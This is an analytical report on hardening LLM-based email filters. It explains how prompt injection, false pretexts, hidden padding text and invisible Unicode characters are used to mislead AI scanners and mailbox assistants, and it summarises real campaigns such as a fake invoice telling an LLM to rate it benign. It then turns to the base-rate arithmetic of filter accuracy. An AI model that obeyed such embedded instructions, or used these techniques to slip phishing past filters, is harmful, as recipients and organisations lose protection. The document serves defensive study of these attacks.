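# Hardening language models for email security: what it requires and whether it is enough

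## How language models are used to filter email, and why a message can mislead them

An email filter is software that decides what happens to an incoming message before a person reads it. Much of its work is detecting phishing messages, which trick people into giving up credentials, money or access. Filters have long relied on lists of bad senders, checks on a message's origin, and statistical classifiers that flag suspicious wording. Since 2024, several vendors have added large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chat assistants, because an LLM can judge the intent behind a politely worded payment request.

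The attacker writes the text that the model reads, so the words meant to fool a person can also mislead the filter. Hardening means changing the model, or the system around it, so that deliberate manipulation succeeds less often or does less harm. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) states that current models need "substantial hardening" before deployment in email security. Whether that is right, and what hardening would require, depends on what a filter does with a message and which part of that work the model does.

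### One message on its way to the inbox

In infrastructure phishing, an attacker uses one domain, which they own, for both the sender address and the link. For example, an attacker who wants an accounts clerk's login details might register a domain that differs by one letter from a supplier's. The attacker then emails the clerk from an address at that domain about an overdue invoice and includes a link to a fake login page on the same domain.

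Microsoft Defender for Office 365 filters email in four phases, and most mail passes through them in order. In the first phase, at the edge of the network, it compares the connecting server's IP address and the sending domain with records of past abuse. A domain the attacker registered last week has no such record, so the invoice email passes this check.

The next step is sender authentication, which relies on three standards. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), specified in *RFC 7208* (Kitterman, 2014), lets a domain's owner publish which hosts may send mail under its name. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a domain claim some responsibility for a message by attaching a cryptographic signature. Under DMARC, currently specified in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes when SPF or DKIM has validated a domain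 that matches the one in the "From" line.

The invoice email can pass all three checks because the attacker owns the domain and can publish its SPF record and sign its mail. Herr and Levine state that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use, and they leave lookalike domains and content analysis outside the standard's scope. Authentication gives the filter a reliable name to use when it looks up a sender's reputation. This helps a good deal when the sender is an established supplier, but very little when the domain is a week old.

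So the third phase, content filtering, determines the outcome. Antivirus software scans attachments. The filter opens unfamiliar attachments and suspicious links in a sandbox, an isolated machine where malicious code can do no damage, and machine-learning classifiers score the headers, the body and the links. The filter uses these results to reach a verdict, which is its decision to deliver, quarantine or block the message. In Microsoft's products, the filter first classifies the message by type, and then, according to Microsoft, the organisation's own policies determine the action.

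Quarantine holds a message outside the inbox, where an administrator can release it. After delivery, in the fourth phase, the filter checks links again when the recipient clicks them, and it can remove a message from the mailbox if later evidence shows it should not have been delivered. The clerk can also report the email as suspicious, which adds an alert to the queue of the organisation's security analysts.

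### Where the language model sits

An LLM can help filter email without processing live mail. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes using an LLM to tag millions of unwanted messages by type, such as phishing that imitates a sales approach. Cloudflare then trained a smaller, specialised model on the messages with that tag. The smaller model gives incoming mail a risk score, which the filter weighs together with sender reputation, link behaviour and past history. Cloudflare says that customers' reports of missed messages of this type fell from an average of 965 a day in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 in the fourth, though fewer attacks would also reduce the number of reports. An attacker who misleads the LLM corrupts a training label, which does harm only if it happens often enough to change how the smaller model scores mail.

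Other vendors let the model judge mail as it arrives. Chitrakar (2024), in *Microsoft Ignite*, announced an LLM in Microsoft's filtering stack that analyzes the sender's intent and sorts messages into categories such as payroll fraud or gift card scams before delivery. A 2024 Cisco white paper described a narrower use. Cisco's other detectors score the mail first, and the LLM receives only messages that look suspicious but not suspicious enough to block without risking false alarms. The LLM's prompt includes the email's content and headers, along with information from those detectors.

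These two arrangements expose an organisation to different degrees of risk. If an LLM can clear messages that other checks would have stopped, an attacker who misleads it can get those messages delivered. Cisco's LLM can only block additional messages, so if an attacker misleads it into passing one, that message goes where it would have gone without the LLM.

A model can also help analysts. In their portal, analysts can search and sort by the categories that Chitrakar describes. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent does more of the work itself. When a user reports an email, the agent reads it, has its files and links opened in a sandbox, examines screenshots, checks threat intelligence, and writes a verdict with its reasons for an analyst to read.

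It also acts on that verdict, which makes it an agent in the stricter sense, a model whose output changes something without a person's approval. According to Microsoft's documentation, when the agent judges an alert to be a false alarm, it labels the alert "False Positive" and resolves it; when it judges an alert malicious, it leaves the alert open for an analyst. To do this, the agent needs permission to read the content of reported mail and to manage alerts. The clerk was right to suspect the invoice email and report it, but if the email misleads the agent, the agent closes the alert and the phishing message drops out of the analysts' open work.

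Some messages target only a model. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that a model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. The target may be an AI assistant that summarises a mailbox long after the filter has finished. In July 2026 Microsoft began previewing a check that classes such messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before AI tools can process them, with general availability scheduled for early September. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that the check runs alongside the existing ones and needs no new policy.

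### Four measures on one small example

For example, a filter might receive 1,000 messages, of which 50 are phishing and 950 are legitimate. It flags 45 of the phishing messages and 19 of the legitimate ones. Attackers then add text to the 45 flagged phishing messages to mislead the filter's model, and 9 of them now reach the inbox.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of phishing messages that the filter catches | 45 of 50, or 90% |
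| False positive rate | Share of legitimate messages that the filter wrongly flags | 19 of 950, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that really are phishing | 45 of 64, or about 70% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that produce the result the attacker wants | 9 of 45, or 20% |

After the attack, recall falls to 72% (36 of 50) but the false positive rate stays the same, so a team that monitored only false positives would miss the drop.

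The attack success rate needs the most care, because testers choose different denominators. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) counts only cases that the model judged correctly before the attack, as the table does. A tester who instead reworked all 50 phishing messages, including the 5 that the filter had missed from the start, might count 14 successes and report 28% for the same filter. Testers also define success differently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on Google's Gemini models as successful only if the model produced a particular function call containing the user's private information in the correct format. That is much harder to achieve than a wrong verdict, so a rate from one kind of test shouldn't be used in place of a rate from the other.

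The table omits plain accuracy, the share of all messages judged correctly, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 95%, close to the example filter's 97.6%. In the announcement, Chitrakar claimed 99.995% "attacker intent detection accuracy" for Microsoft's LLM without giving a recall or false positive rate alongside it, so a buyer can't tell from the figure how much phishing gets through.

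### Why instructions and message arrive as one stream

The operator of an LLM filter writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that set out the model's task and the answers it may give. For each email, the filtering software joins the message text to those instructions, and a tokeniser splits the combined text into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model receives the tokens as a single sequence and predicts what follows, one token at a time, until it has produced a verdict.

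In Liu and colleagues' notation, I is the operator's instructions, x is the email and s is text that the attacker appends to it. The model's verdict is f(I, x ∥ s), where ∥ means joining end to end. The attacker can't change I, but the model processes all of this text together, and nothing in the architecture prevents tokens in s from influencing the verdict in the way that tokens in I are supposed to. A developer can put tags around the email to mark where it begins and ends, but the tags are tokens too, and they help only as far as training has taught the model to treat the text between them differently.

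In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection differs in kind from older security flaws. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in SQL injection an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that an LLM has no equivalent, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'".

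David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix an LLM. He says they should therefore reduce how often manipulation succeeds and limit what it can do, partly by restricting the model's privileges. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, they should ask whether an LLM is the right tool. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection. His argument is based on how the models work and includes no measurements, so it gives a reason to expect some failures but no estimate of how many.

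Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also accept that current models don't perfectly distinguish instructions from data, and they cite an academic consensus that training alone will not fully solve the problem. They still see much room for improvement short of a full solution. They trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks, a method known as adversarial training, and report that this can make a model harder to attack without noticeable loss on its other tasks. They also want defences at every layer of the system, from the model through the application to the hardware, so that attacks take more resources to build and fail more often. However, they found that models better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack, so an operator can't count on a more capable model to fix the problem.

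David C and Shi and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. David C also recommends techniques that make injection harder, and Shi and colleagues also say that nobody can claim the model is truly robust. They leave open how much risk remains after this work and whether a particular user can accept it. Email filters have always let some phishing through, so the remaining risk alone doesn't rule out LLMs. But wording that works once may work again in ten thousand messages on the same afternoon. Shi and colleagues therefore concentrate on reusable attacks, and recall on ordinary mail doesn't measure a filter's vulnerability to them.

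### Obeying a message and believing it

The attacker could try two versions of the invoice email. In the first, the attacker adds text that the clerk can't see, instructing any model that reads the message to report it as safe. Getting a model to obey instructions planted in a message is called prompt injection. With a mailbox assistant, it can cause more than a wrong verdict. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks Gemini to summarise unread mail, where one email contains an instruction that leads the model to forward the user's private emails to the attacker.

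An attacker can benefit from a model following injected instructions even if it doesn't return a "safe" verdict. Experiments on phishing websites in *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that injected text could also make a model refuse to answer, which breaks the detection process just as well. The failures affected later steps even when the LLM had only a narrow job, such as identifying the brand a page imitated, because those steps relied on its answer.

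The second version of the invoice email contains no command. It states that the company's security team sent it as a training exercise. The model carries on with exactly the task that its operator set, takes the statement as evidence, and concludes that the email is harmless. It has believed the message, and the statement is a false pretext: a claim that the model accepts as evidence although it commands nothing. ("Obey" and "believe" are shorthand here for two ways in which text can shift a model's output. Neither word implies anything about an inner life.)

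Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling the first kind of attack goal hijacking and the second reasoning hijacking. They define reasoning hijacking by three conditions: the task instruction is unchanged, no injected text directly commands a verdict or a change of task, and the verdict still changes. Their attack gives the model false rules for deciding what counts as spam and a made-up chain of reasoning that applies those rules to the email. It exploits the fact that almost any spam message lacks a few of the usual signs of spam, which an attacker can present as requirements for a spam verdict.

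They tested this on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B. A goal-hijacking attack that combined several known tricks succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended model and 64.2% of the time once the prompt included a defensive instruction. The same instruction reduced the success rate of the false-rules attack only from 92.7% to 86.9%, which shows that a defence can weaken one kind of attack considerably and leave the other almost intact. Another goal-hijacking method stayed at 100% under every prompt-based defence they tried, so commands are not always easier to defend against. The results also concern only spam and a model far smaller than the leading ones, and their success rate includes legitimate mail that the attack turned into spam.

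If someone solved David C's problem completely, the model would have separate channels for instructions and data, and nothing in the data channel could ever act as an instruction. The first version of the invoice email would fail against this model every time. Some of Liu and colleagues' attacks might fail too, because they supply a rule for judging mail, which only the operator has the authority to set, and the data channel would mark that rule as part of the email. The training-exercise version of the invoice email would work as well as before.

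An email filter has to draw conclusions from what a message says, such as who the sender claims to be, what they want and why they say it is urgent, whereas a database can store a customer's name whether or not it is true. If the model disregarded every statement the attacker might have invented, it would have no text left to judge. Evidence other than statements can also mislead it. In the invoice email, the sender's domain matches the link's domain, as it does in much honest mail. A model that counts this match in the email's favour has been misled by the attacker without relying on any false statement.

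The pretext also works because it is sometimes true. Security teams send simulated phishing emails to their own staff, so an email that mentions a training exercise may really be part of one. A real exercise and an attack can use the same words, in which case it is impossible to tell them apart from the text alone.

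## What attackers have tried against AI email filters

Since 2025, security companies and individual researchers have found phishing emails that contain text meant for an AI system. Some of this text is an instruction to reach a particular verdict, and some only makes the message resemble ordinary mail. None of the cases below includes evidence that the text changed a filter's verdict, but successful attacks may be underreported because a security company mostly sees the attacks its own product caught.

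### Text that tells the model what to conclude

On September 6, 2025, an attacker sent a fake Booking.com invoice containing a large block of text hidden from the recipient. The security company StrongestLayer analysed the email, and SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reported its findings. The hidden text instructed "LLM" to classify the email as benign and supplied a ready-made assessment that described it as a routine notice from a business partner and rated the risk as low. The attacker also added irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that detect the language of a message.

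The instruction is a prompt injection, while the ready-made assessment works more like a false pretext.

The invoice's attachment exploited a Windows flaw from 2022 and downloaded a second file, which contained more text aimed at AI tools. The attacker evidently expected a model to examine the code as well as the email. SC Media writes that the attack used prompt injections "to bypass AI-driven security scanners", but it doesn't name a scanner that let the email through.

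Four days before that invoice went out, the personal blog promptbait (2025) described a phishing email to a Gmail user. The recipient saw a notice about an expiring password. An email can carry its body in both HTML and plain text, and mail programs normally display the HTML. The attacker put a prompt for AI systems in the plain-text version. According to promptbait, the prompt was meant to make the model reason at length so that it wouldn't label the message as phishing. A filter has limited time for each message, so a model that reasons for too long might leave the decision to weaker checks.

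TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* covers what may be the same campaign. It quotes a researcher who took the hidden text as evidence that attackers were experimenting with ways to evade AI. However, he couldn't be certain of the attacker's intent and said the text might be "obfuscation noise or even a false flag".

The purpose of another case is also uncertain. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security found. The attackers used compromised business accounts to send fake document-sharing notices. The button in the email led through a Google address to a page that stole credentials. A paragraph in small grey type appeared below the button, after a long blank space. It imitated the data that a browser might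 give an AI assistant about the user's open tabs, then continued in the first person, as if the assistant were describing its own work.

Scholten and Filar interpret this as an attempt to make a model treat the attacker's text as its own reasoning. But the paragraph contains no request for a benign verdict, and it closely resembles the background instructions that a browser assistant might receive. The attacker may have pasted it in by accident after using such an assistant to write the email. Scholten and Filar don't discuss this possibility, though they suggest other purposes for the fake data, such as serving as a token for tracking the phishing kit.

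Sublime's product flagged the emails. It had plenty of other evidence, including a sender with no previous contact with the company, a suspicious redirect and an unrelated email thread pasted below the lure.

### Harmless text as padding

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, also at Sublime, described a more common tactic, in which attackers hide ordinary text in an email instead of commands. One attacker sent a fake warning about a cloud storage account and copied the small print of a real Adidas newsletter into it at font size zero. Another sent a health insurance lure containing several paragraphs of fiction in almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott traced the fiction to a romance novel on a reading site.

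Bertiger and Wescott think the first attacker chose the newsletter because spam filters had already accepted it. A classifier weighs all the text it receives, so a large amount of harmless text can offset a short suspicious passage. They say this could change a verdict if the hidden text is rich enough and the other signs of phishing are weak enough. In both of their examples, the other signs were strong, and Sublime's product flagged the emails.

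Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had first noticed the tactic about three months before the interview and had seen "a few dozen" unique cases that week.

Bertiger and Wescott call this padding "indirect prompt injection". Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses that term for hidden text meant to change a verdict, and "direct" for attempts to make an agent take an action. Padding contains no instructions, so a definition that requires a model to follow the attacker's instructions would exclude it. Scholten and Filar write that verdict-changing attacks make up almost all the prompt injection they see, and their total therefore includes emails that contain no instructions.

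Attackers also hid text long before vendors put LLMs in email filters. In August 2021, Microsoft (2021) listed padding with invisible characters and zero-size fonts among the tricks it was seeing in phishing emails. So hidden text alone doesn't prove that the attacker was targeting a language model, and the newsletter text could just as well have been meant for an older statistical classifier.

### Invisible characters in millions of messages

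*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a much larger campaign that Microsoft found while searching for hidden instructions, though the messages contained none. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a largely disused block of "tag" characters. These duplicate the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation, but most programs don't display them. An attacker can use them to write a sentence that a model can read but a person can't see. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, and it became a popular demonstration of prompt injection during 2025.

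Kochavi and Wolstencroft's team wrote a search rule that flagged any email containing a tag character. At first it also flagged legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which Unicode builds from tag characters. After the team excluded those, most of the remaining hits came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

On February 8, 2026, the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. Most came from about 150 domains with names suggesting business loans, and the messages offered funding and credit lines. The attackers sent them through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform with an established reputation, almost entirely on weekdays. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and it dropped sharply again after May 15.

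In the messages Microsoft sampled, the attackers had inserted a single invisible character into words such as "funding". The recipient still saw the normal word, but a filter searching for that exact sequence of letters wouldn't find it. A tokeniser might also split the word into "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding", so that a machine-learning classifier no longer received the token it had learned to associate with loan scams. Kochavi and Wolstencroft think attackers gain more from evading these classifiers than from evading keyword filters. They infer this from how such filters work, since nothing in the messages identifies the intended target.

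Press reports give different figures for the campaign's peak. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* gives 2.37 million messages "a weekday", and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* gives more than 2.3 million "every day". The Indian Express reports a rise to 2.5 million within four days of the first jump.

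Microsoft's post explains most of the difference. Its chart of the first week peaks at over 2.3 million on February 11, while the peak for the whole period was 2.37 million on February 26. Weekday volumes in the intense first phase ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, so neither figure describes a typical day. The Indian Express's figure of 2.5 million is higher than Microsoft's peak.

All these figures count messages that matched the signature, whether or not they reached an inbox. Microsoft says other layers of Defender, such as sender reputation and link checks, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. If that share held on the busiest day, those layers missed fewer than about 24,000 messages that day. Microsoft doesn't say how many of those reached an inbox.

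The Next Web concluded that the campaign failed. It mostly did against Microsoft's filter, but the telemetry doesn't cover organisations that use other products. The attackers kept using the characters for three months, which might mean that the technique worked somewhere, or only that bulk email is cheap. The wider campaign began before they adopted the technique and continued after they dropped it.

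### Messages for both the recipient and an AI assistant

A message can also use different tricks on the recipient and on the assistant that summarises their mail. Infosecurity Magazine reported on one such campaign, which the security company Barracuda described on October 7, 2026. The email looked like internal correspondence from a public-sector domain, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It carried a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the text, a common way to stop filters from inspecting a file. If the recipient overlooked the email, hidden instructions could make their assistant present it as urgent or legitimate.

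In this campaign, the locked attachment hindered the filter, while the prompt injection was aimed at a model that would read the email after delivery. Barracuda said only that the injection might affect the assistant, and didn't say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

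Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum about recent attacks in which the HTML and plain-text versions of an email were completely different. The recipient saw the HTML, and the plain text contained the prompt injection, as in the Gmail case. Later in October 2026, Sublime Security's *Attack spotlight* listed an invoice fraud campaign with prompt injection aimed at AI agents that handle email.

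Reports of harm are much rarer than reports of attempts. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Forcepoint used an isolated lab and synthetic data to measure how hidden text changes an email summary.

### The attacks sorted by aim

Sorting the attacks by their intended effect on the model is more useful than sorting them by how they hide text, because a defence against one aim may do nothing against another. An attacker can use the same zero-size font to hide a command or a newsletter, so the hiding method is a poor guide to the aim.

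| Aim | What the attacker adds | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Command the model | An instruction to return a particular verdict or summary | Real mail: the Booking.com invoice and the emails aimed at assistants |
| Supply false evidence | A claim or decoy that makes the message look legitimate | Real mail: the assessment in the Booking.com invoice and unrelated email threads. Laboratory: false rules for judging spam |
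| Dilute the evidence | Harmless text unrelated to the lure | Real mail: the newsletter and the romance novel |
| Break the output | Text that makes the model refuse or give an unusable answer | Laboratory: tests on phishing websites |
| Exhaust the system | Text that draws the model into long reasoning | Real mail: the Gmail password notice, if promptbait interprets it correctly |

The two laboratory entries come from Liu and colleagues and from *Clouding the Mirror*. None of the campaigns above used the training-exercise pretext either, although it needs no hidden text and would be easy to write.

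Microsoft's Unicode campaign fits none of the five aims. The attackers tried to hide evidence already in the message by making incriminating words harder for software to recognise.

Attackers can also plant false evidence outside the email. Infosecurity Magazine's *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* describes Athena StealthRoute, a service that sells phishing tools. When a security scanner opens a link, the service can show it a harmless page while the intended victim gets the malicious one. The security company Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages with the service's distinctive links, sent to around 2,280 organisations in the six months to October 9, 2026. The decoy pages target scanners in general, not language models specifically, but an LLM that relies on a scanner's report would receive the false result even if nothing in the email was designed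 to mislead it.

### How much the reports can establish

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell email security. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), a post about how attackers poison AI tools, also promotes the company's email protection suite. A vendor has reason to present the threat as serious and its product as effective, and reporting a caught attack does both. An attack that misled both the filter and the recipient would be reported only if someone discovered it later, so the lack of confirmed successes is weak evidence that these attacks fail.

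Even when a filter catches an email, the hidden text may have made it look much less suspicious, just not enough to get it through. A tester could check this by submitting the same email with and without the hidden text and comparing the verdicts. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had done this with invisible characters in its own moderation system and that the verdicts were the same, but its statement includes no figures.

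Press coverage can overstate what a vendor found. Hackread's article on the padding tactic is titled *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, although Wescott had not seen the tactic work.

It is also hard to tell how common the attacks are. Bertiger and Wescott say that prompt injection in its "headline form", such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, accounts for less than 1% of what they see. They don't say whether that means 1% of prompt injections or of all malicious email. Wescott's few dozen unique cases a week could each represent one message or thousands of copies.

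Paubox cites a Microsoft figure of 8.3 billion phishing emails detected in the first quarter of 2026, or about 92 million a day. At its peak, the Unicode campaign would have been less than 3% of that daily average. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to a model.

These proportions could change quickly, because attackers have more reason to target AI defences as more organisations adopt them. In a survey by the security company Mimecast, cited by IT Brew, 55% of organisations used AI for threat detection and monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier.

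Attackers can also buy tools that test whether their messages get through. According to TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, researchers at the security company Varonis examined a phishing kit called TheMailer, which sellers have advertised on a criminal forum since March 2026 for $3,000 to $6,000. The kit sends test messages and checks where they arrive. If one lands in the spam folder, an AI model rewrites it and the kit tries again. TechRadar gives no measured success rate. If the feature works as described, the kit's users learn which wording gets through before they contact any victims, and the filter's vendor may never notice the tests.

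## How accurate the filter has to be

Most of the mail that reaches a filter is legitimate, so a filter that wrongly flags even a few percent of it can flag far more legitimate messages than phishing ones. Before looking at any model, an organisation can work out how many errors it could accept. It needs to know its mail volume, roughly how much of that mail is phishing, and roughly how much harm each kind of error does.

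### Why a small false positive rate matters

Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 messages a day, and 1% of them, or 1,000, are phishing. A filter with 95% recall catches 950 of these. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate messages. Of the 5,900 flagged messages, 950 are phishing, so precision is 16%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter wrongly flags 99 messages and precision rises to 91%.

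In general, if q is the share of mail that is phishing, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

Rearranging this gives the highest false positive rate that still allows a chosen precision P:

f = qr(1 − P) / ((1 − q)P)

In the example, a precision of 90% requires a false positive rate of at most about 0.11%. This limit shrinks almost in proportion to the share of mail that is phishing, so if phishing made up 0.1% of mail, the limit would be about 0.011%.

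| False positive rate (recall 95%) | Legitimate messages flagged per day, if 1% of mail is phishing | Precision, if 1% is phishing | Precision, if 0.1% is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 16% | 2% |
| 1% | 990 | 49% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 91% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 99% | 90% |

Ignoring q when judging a detector is called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and concludes that the field still has no clear idea how low that rate must be. *PhreshPhish* (2025) tested four models that detect phishing websites, and all four performed worse as the share of phishing in the test data fell from 5% to 0.05%.

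The problem is hard to see in many test sets because about half of their messages are phishing. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) used 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing, to compare three LLMs with Jev, a model that returns a decision and a confidence value instead of text. Jev did best, with 98% recall and 71% precision. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails, or 38%. With the same error rates, its precision in the 100,000-message example would be 2.5%.

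This is weak evidence about what 2026 models can do, because the models tested received only details such as the sender, the subject line and the number of spelling errors, not the message body. But the arithmetic applies to any balanced test. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both measures can mislead when the test data contain too many of those events.

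### Weighing a missed attack against a false alarm

A filter with low precision can still be worth using. The filter with 16% precision produces about 5.2 false alarms for each phishing message it catches, so it is better than no filter if a missed phishing message costs the organisation more than 5.2 times as much as a false alarm.

To compare two settings, let m be the cost of a missed phishing message and c the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per message is

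q(1 − r)m + (1 − q)fc

If a stricter setting raised recall from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the filter in the example would catch 30 more phishing messages a day and wrongly flag 396 more legitimate ones. The stricter setting would be worth using only if a missed phishing message does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm.

How accurate the filter has to be depends on what it does with a flagged message. A warning banner on a legitimate email wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, while a contract stuck in quarantine might lose the organisation a sale. The organisation could sensibly use a stricter setting for banners than for quarantine, so it needs a separate limit for each action.

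If a model outputs a probability p that a message is phishing, the filter should flag the message when p is greater than c / (c + m), where c is the cost of a false alarm and m is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%.

This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Malik and colleagues grouped predictions by their stated probability and compared that probability with the share of each group that was phishing. The average gap was 16 percentage points for Jev, and the LLMs did worse. With gaps that large, a 5% threshold means very little. A team would do better to try several thresholds on its own labelled mail and count the errors at each.

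Published scores also give relative weights to false positives and misses. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, ranked products by their spam catch rate minus five times their false positive rate. Because the score combines rates rather than numbers of messages, the weight of each error depends on how much of the mail is spam. A false positive lowers the score five times as much as a miss if half of all mail is spam, but a miss lowers it about 20 times as much as a false positive if only 1% is. Răileanu and Luca acknowledge that customers differ in the balance they want.

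Once the organisation has settled the costs, it can write the limits as daily counts. It might allow 50 missed phishing messages and 99 wrongly quarantined legitimate ones, which means a recall of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The recall limit should also hold for messages that an attacker has altered to mislead the model.

Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* lists a much stricter service commitment of fewer than 1 false positive in 250,000, along with spam effectiveness above 99%. In the example, that false positive rate would mean about two wrongly flagged messages every five days.

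### What tests of email products found

In May 2026, Virus Bulletin, an independent testing organisation, tested 11 email security products on the same stream of mail for 16 days. Răileanu and Luca report that nine of them caught between 99.5% and 99.99% of phishing messages and blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages. The open-source filter Rspamd caught 55% of the phishing and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate mail. Rspamd's premium version caught 94% and blocked 0.17%.

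Zero errors in 1,177 messages doesn't establish an error rate below 0.1%. When a test finds no errors in n messages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For 1,177 messages, that is 0.25%, or about 250 wrongly blocked messages a day in the example. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 legitimate messages without an error, and showing Microsoft's rate of 1 in 250,000 takes about 750,000 such messages.

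Results for one product can also change a lot between tests, so a single test can mislead a buyer. In the December 2025 edition of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Coro Email Security caught 99.91% of phishing but blocked four legitimate messages, a rate of 0.38%, so it narrowly missed certification. In the March 2026 edition, it blocked no legitimate mail but caught only 75% of the phishing. In May it caught 99.84%, again with no false positives.

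Over the same weeks in May, Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) tested two add-ons for Microsoft 365. Microsoft's built-in filter stopped all 3,704 phishing messages, leaving none for the add-ons to catch. It also blocked 5 of 376 legitimate messages, or 1.3%, several thousand times the rate in Microsoft's service commitment. Virus Bulletin used a single test account with particular settings and warns against drawing conclusions about Microsoft 365 in general. Microsoft may also count false positives differently. Even so, an organisation would be unwise to rely on Microsoft's committed rate without checking its own mail.

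Virus Bulletin's phishing results cover messages with malicious links, so they leave out much of the fraud that an LLM is supposed to catch. In business email compromise, an attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or information. SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026) notes that such messages often contain no malicious link or attachment. SE Labs' *Advanced Security Factsheet (email)* (2025) gives Cisco's Secure Email Threat Defense 99% for phishing but 54% for business email compromise. The product received full marks for handling legitimate mail.

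SE Labs tested the product again in March and April 2026 and announced that its protection score had risen from 92% to 97%, while its total score stayed at 94%. In 2025, the total combined points for stopping threats with points for letting legitimate mail through. If SE Labs calculated it the same way in 2026, the score for legitimate mail must have fallen from 100% to below 94%. The product seems to have stopped more attacks but also raised more false alarms, although SE Labs praised its "sensible handling of legitimate email" in the announcement.

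Field data come mainly from vendors. Microsoft (2026) compared its own Defender with rival products on customers' real mail from February to April 2026. It reported that Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats than the next-best gateway, and that add-ons improved detection of malicious mail by an average of only 0.13%. It gave no false positive rates. Microsoft also claims that its LLM triage agent improves verdict accuracy by 77%, but doesn't say how accurate the verdicts were before.

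All of these figures describe whole products, in which sender reputation, link checks and sandboxes may account for most of the accuracy. They show that some products can come close to the example's limits when filtering ordinary phishing, but not how much an LLM contributed or how the product would perform if an attacker misled the LLM.

### What language models achieve on their own

LLMs make far more errors when tested without the rest of a product. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Korba and Anwar, 2026) tested four open models on 250 phishing emails and 250 legitimate ones from volunteers' mailboxes. On its own, Llama4-Scout wrongly flagged 12% of the legitimate emails. The rate fell to 4% when the researchers gave it similar emails from the user's past mail, along with reputation data on domains and links.

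The results imply a recall of about 98% for the improved version. In the 100,000-message example, it would catch 980 phishing messages and wrongly flag 3,960 legitimate ones, for a precision of about 20%. The extra evidence removed two thirds of the false alarms, but the remaining rate of 4% is 40 times the example's limit of 0.1%.

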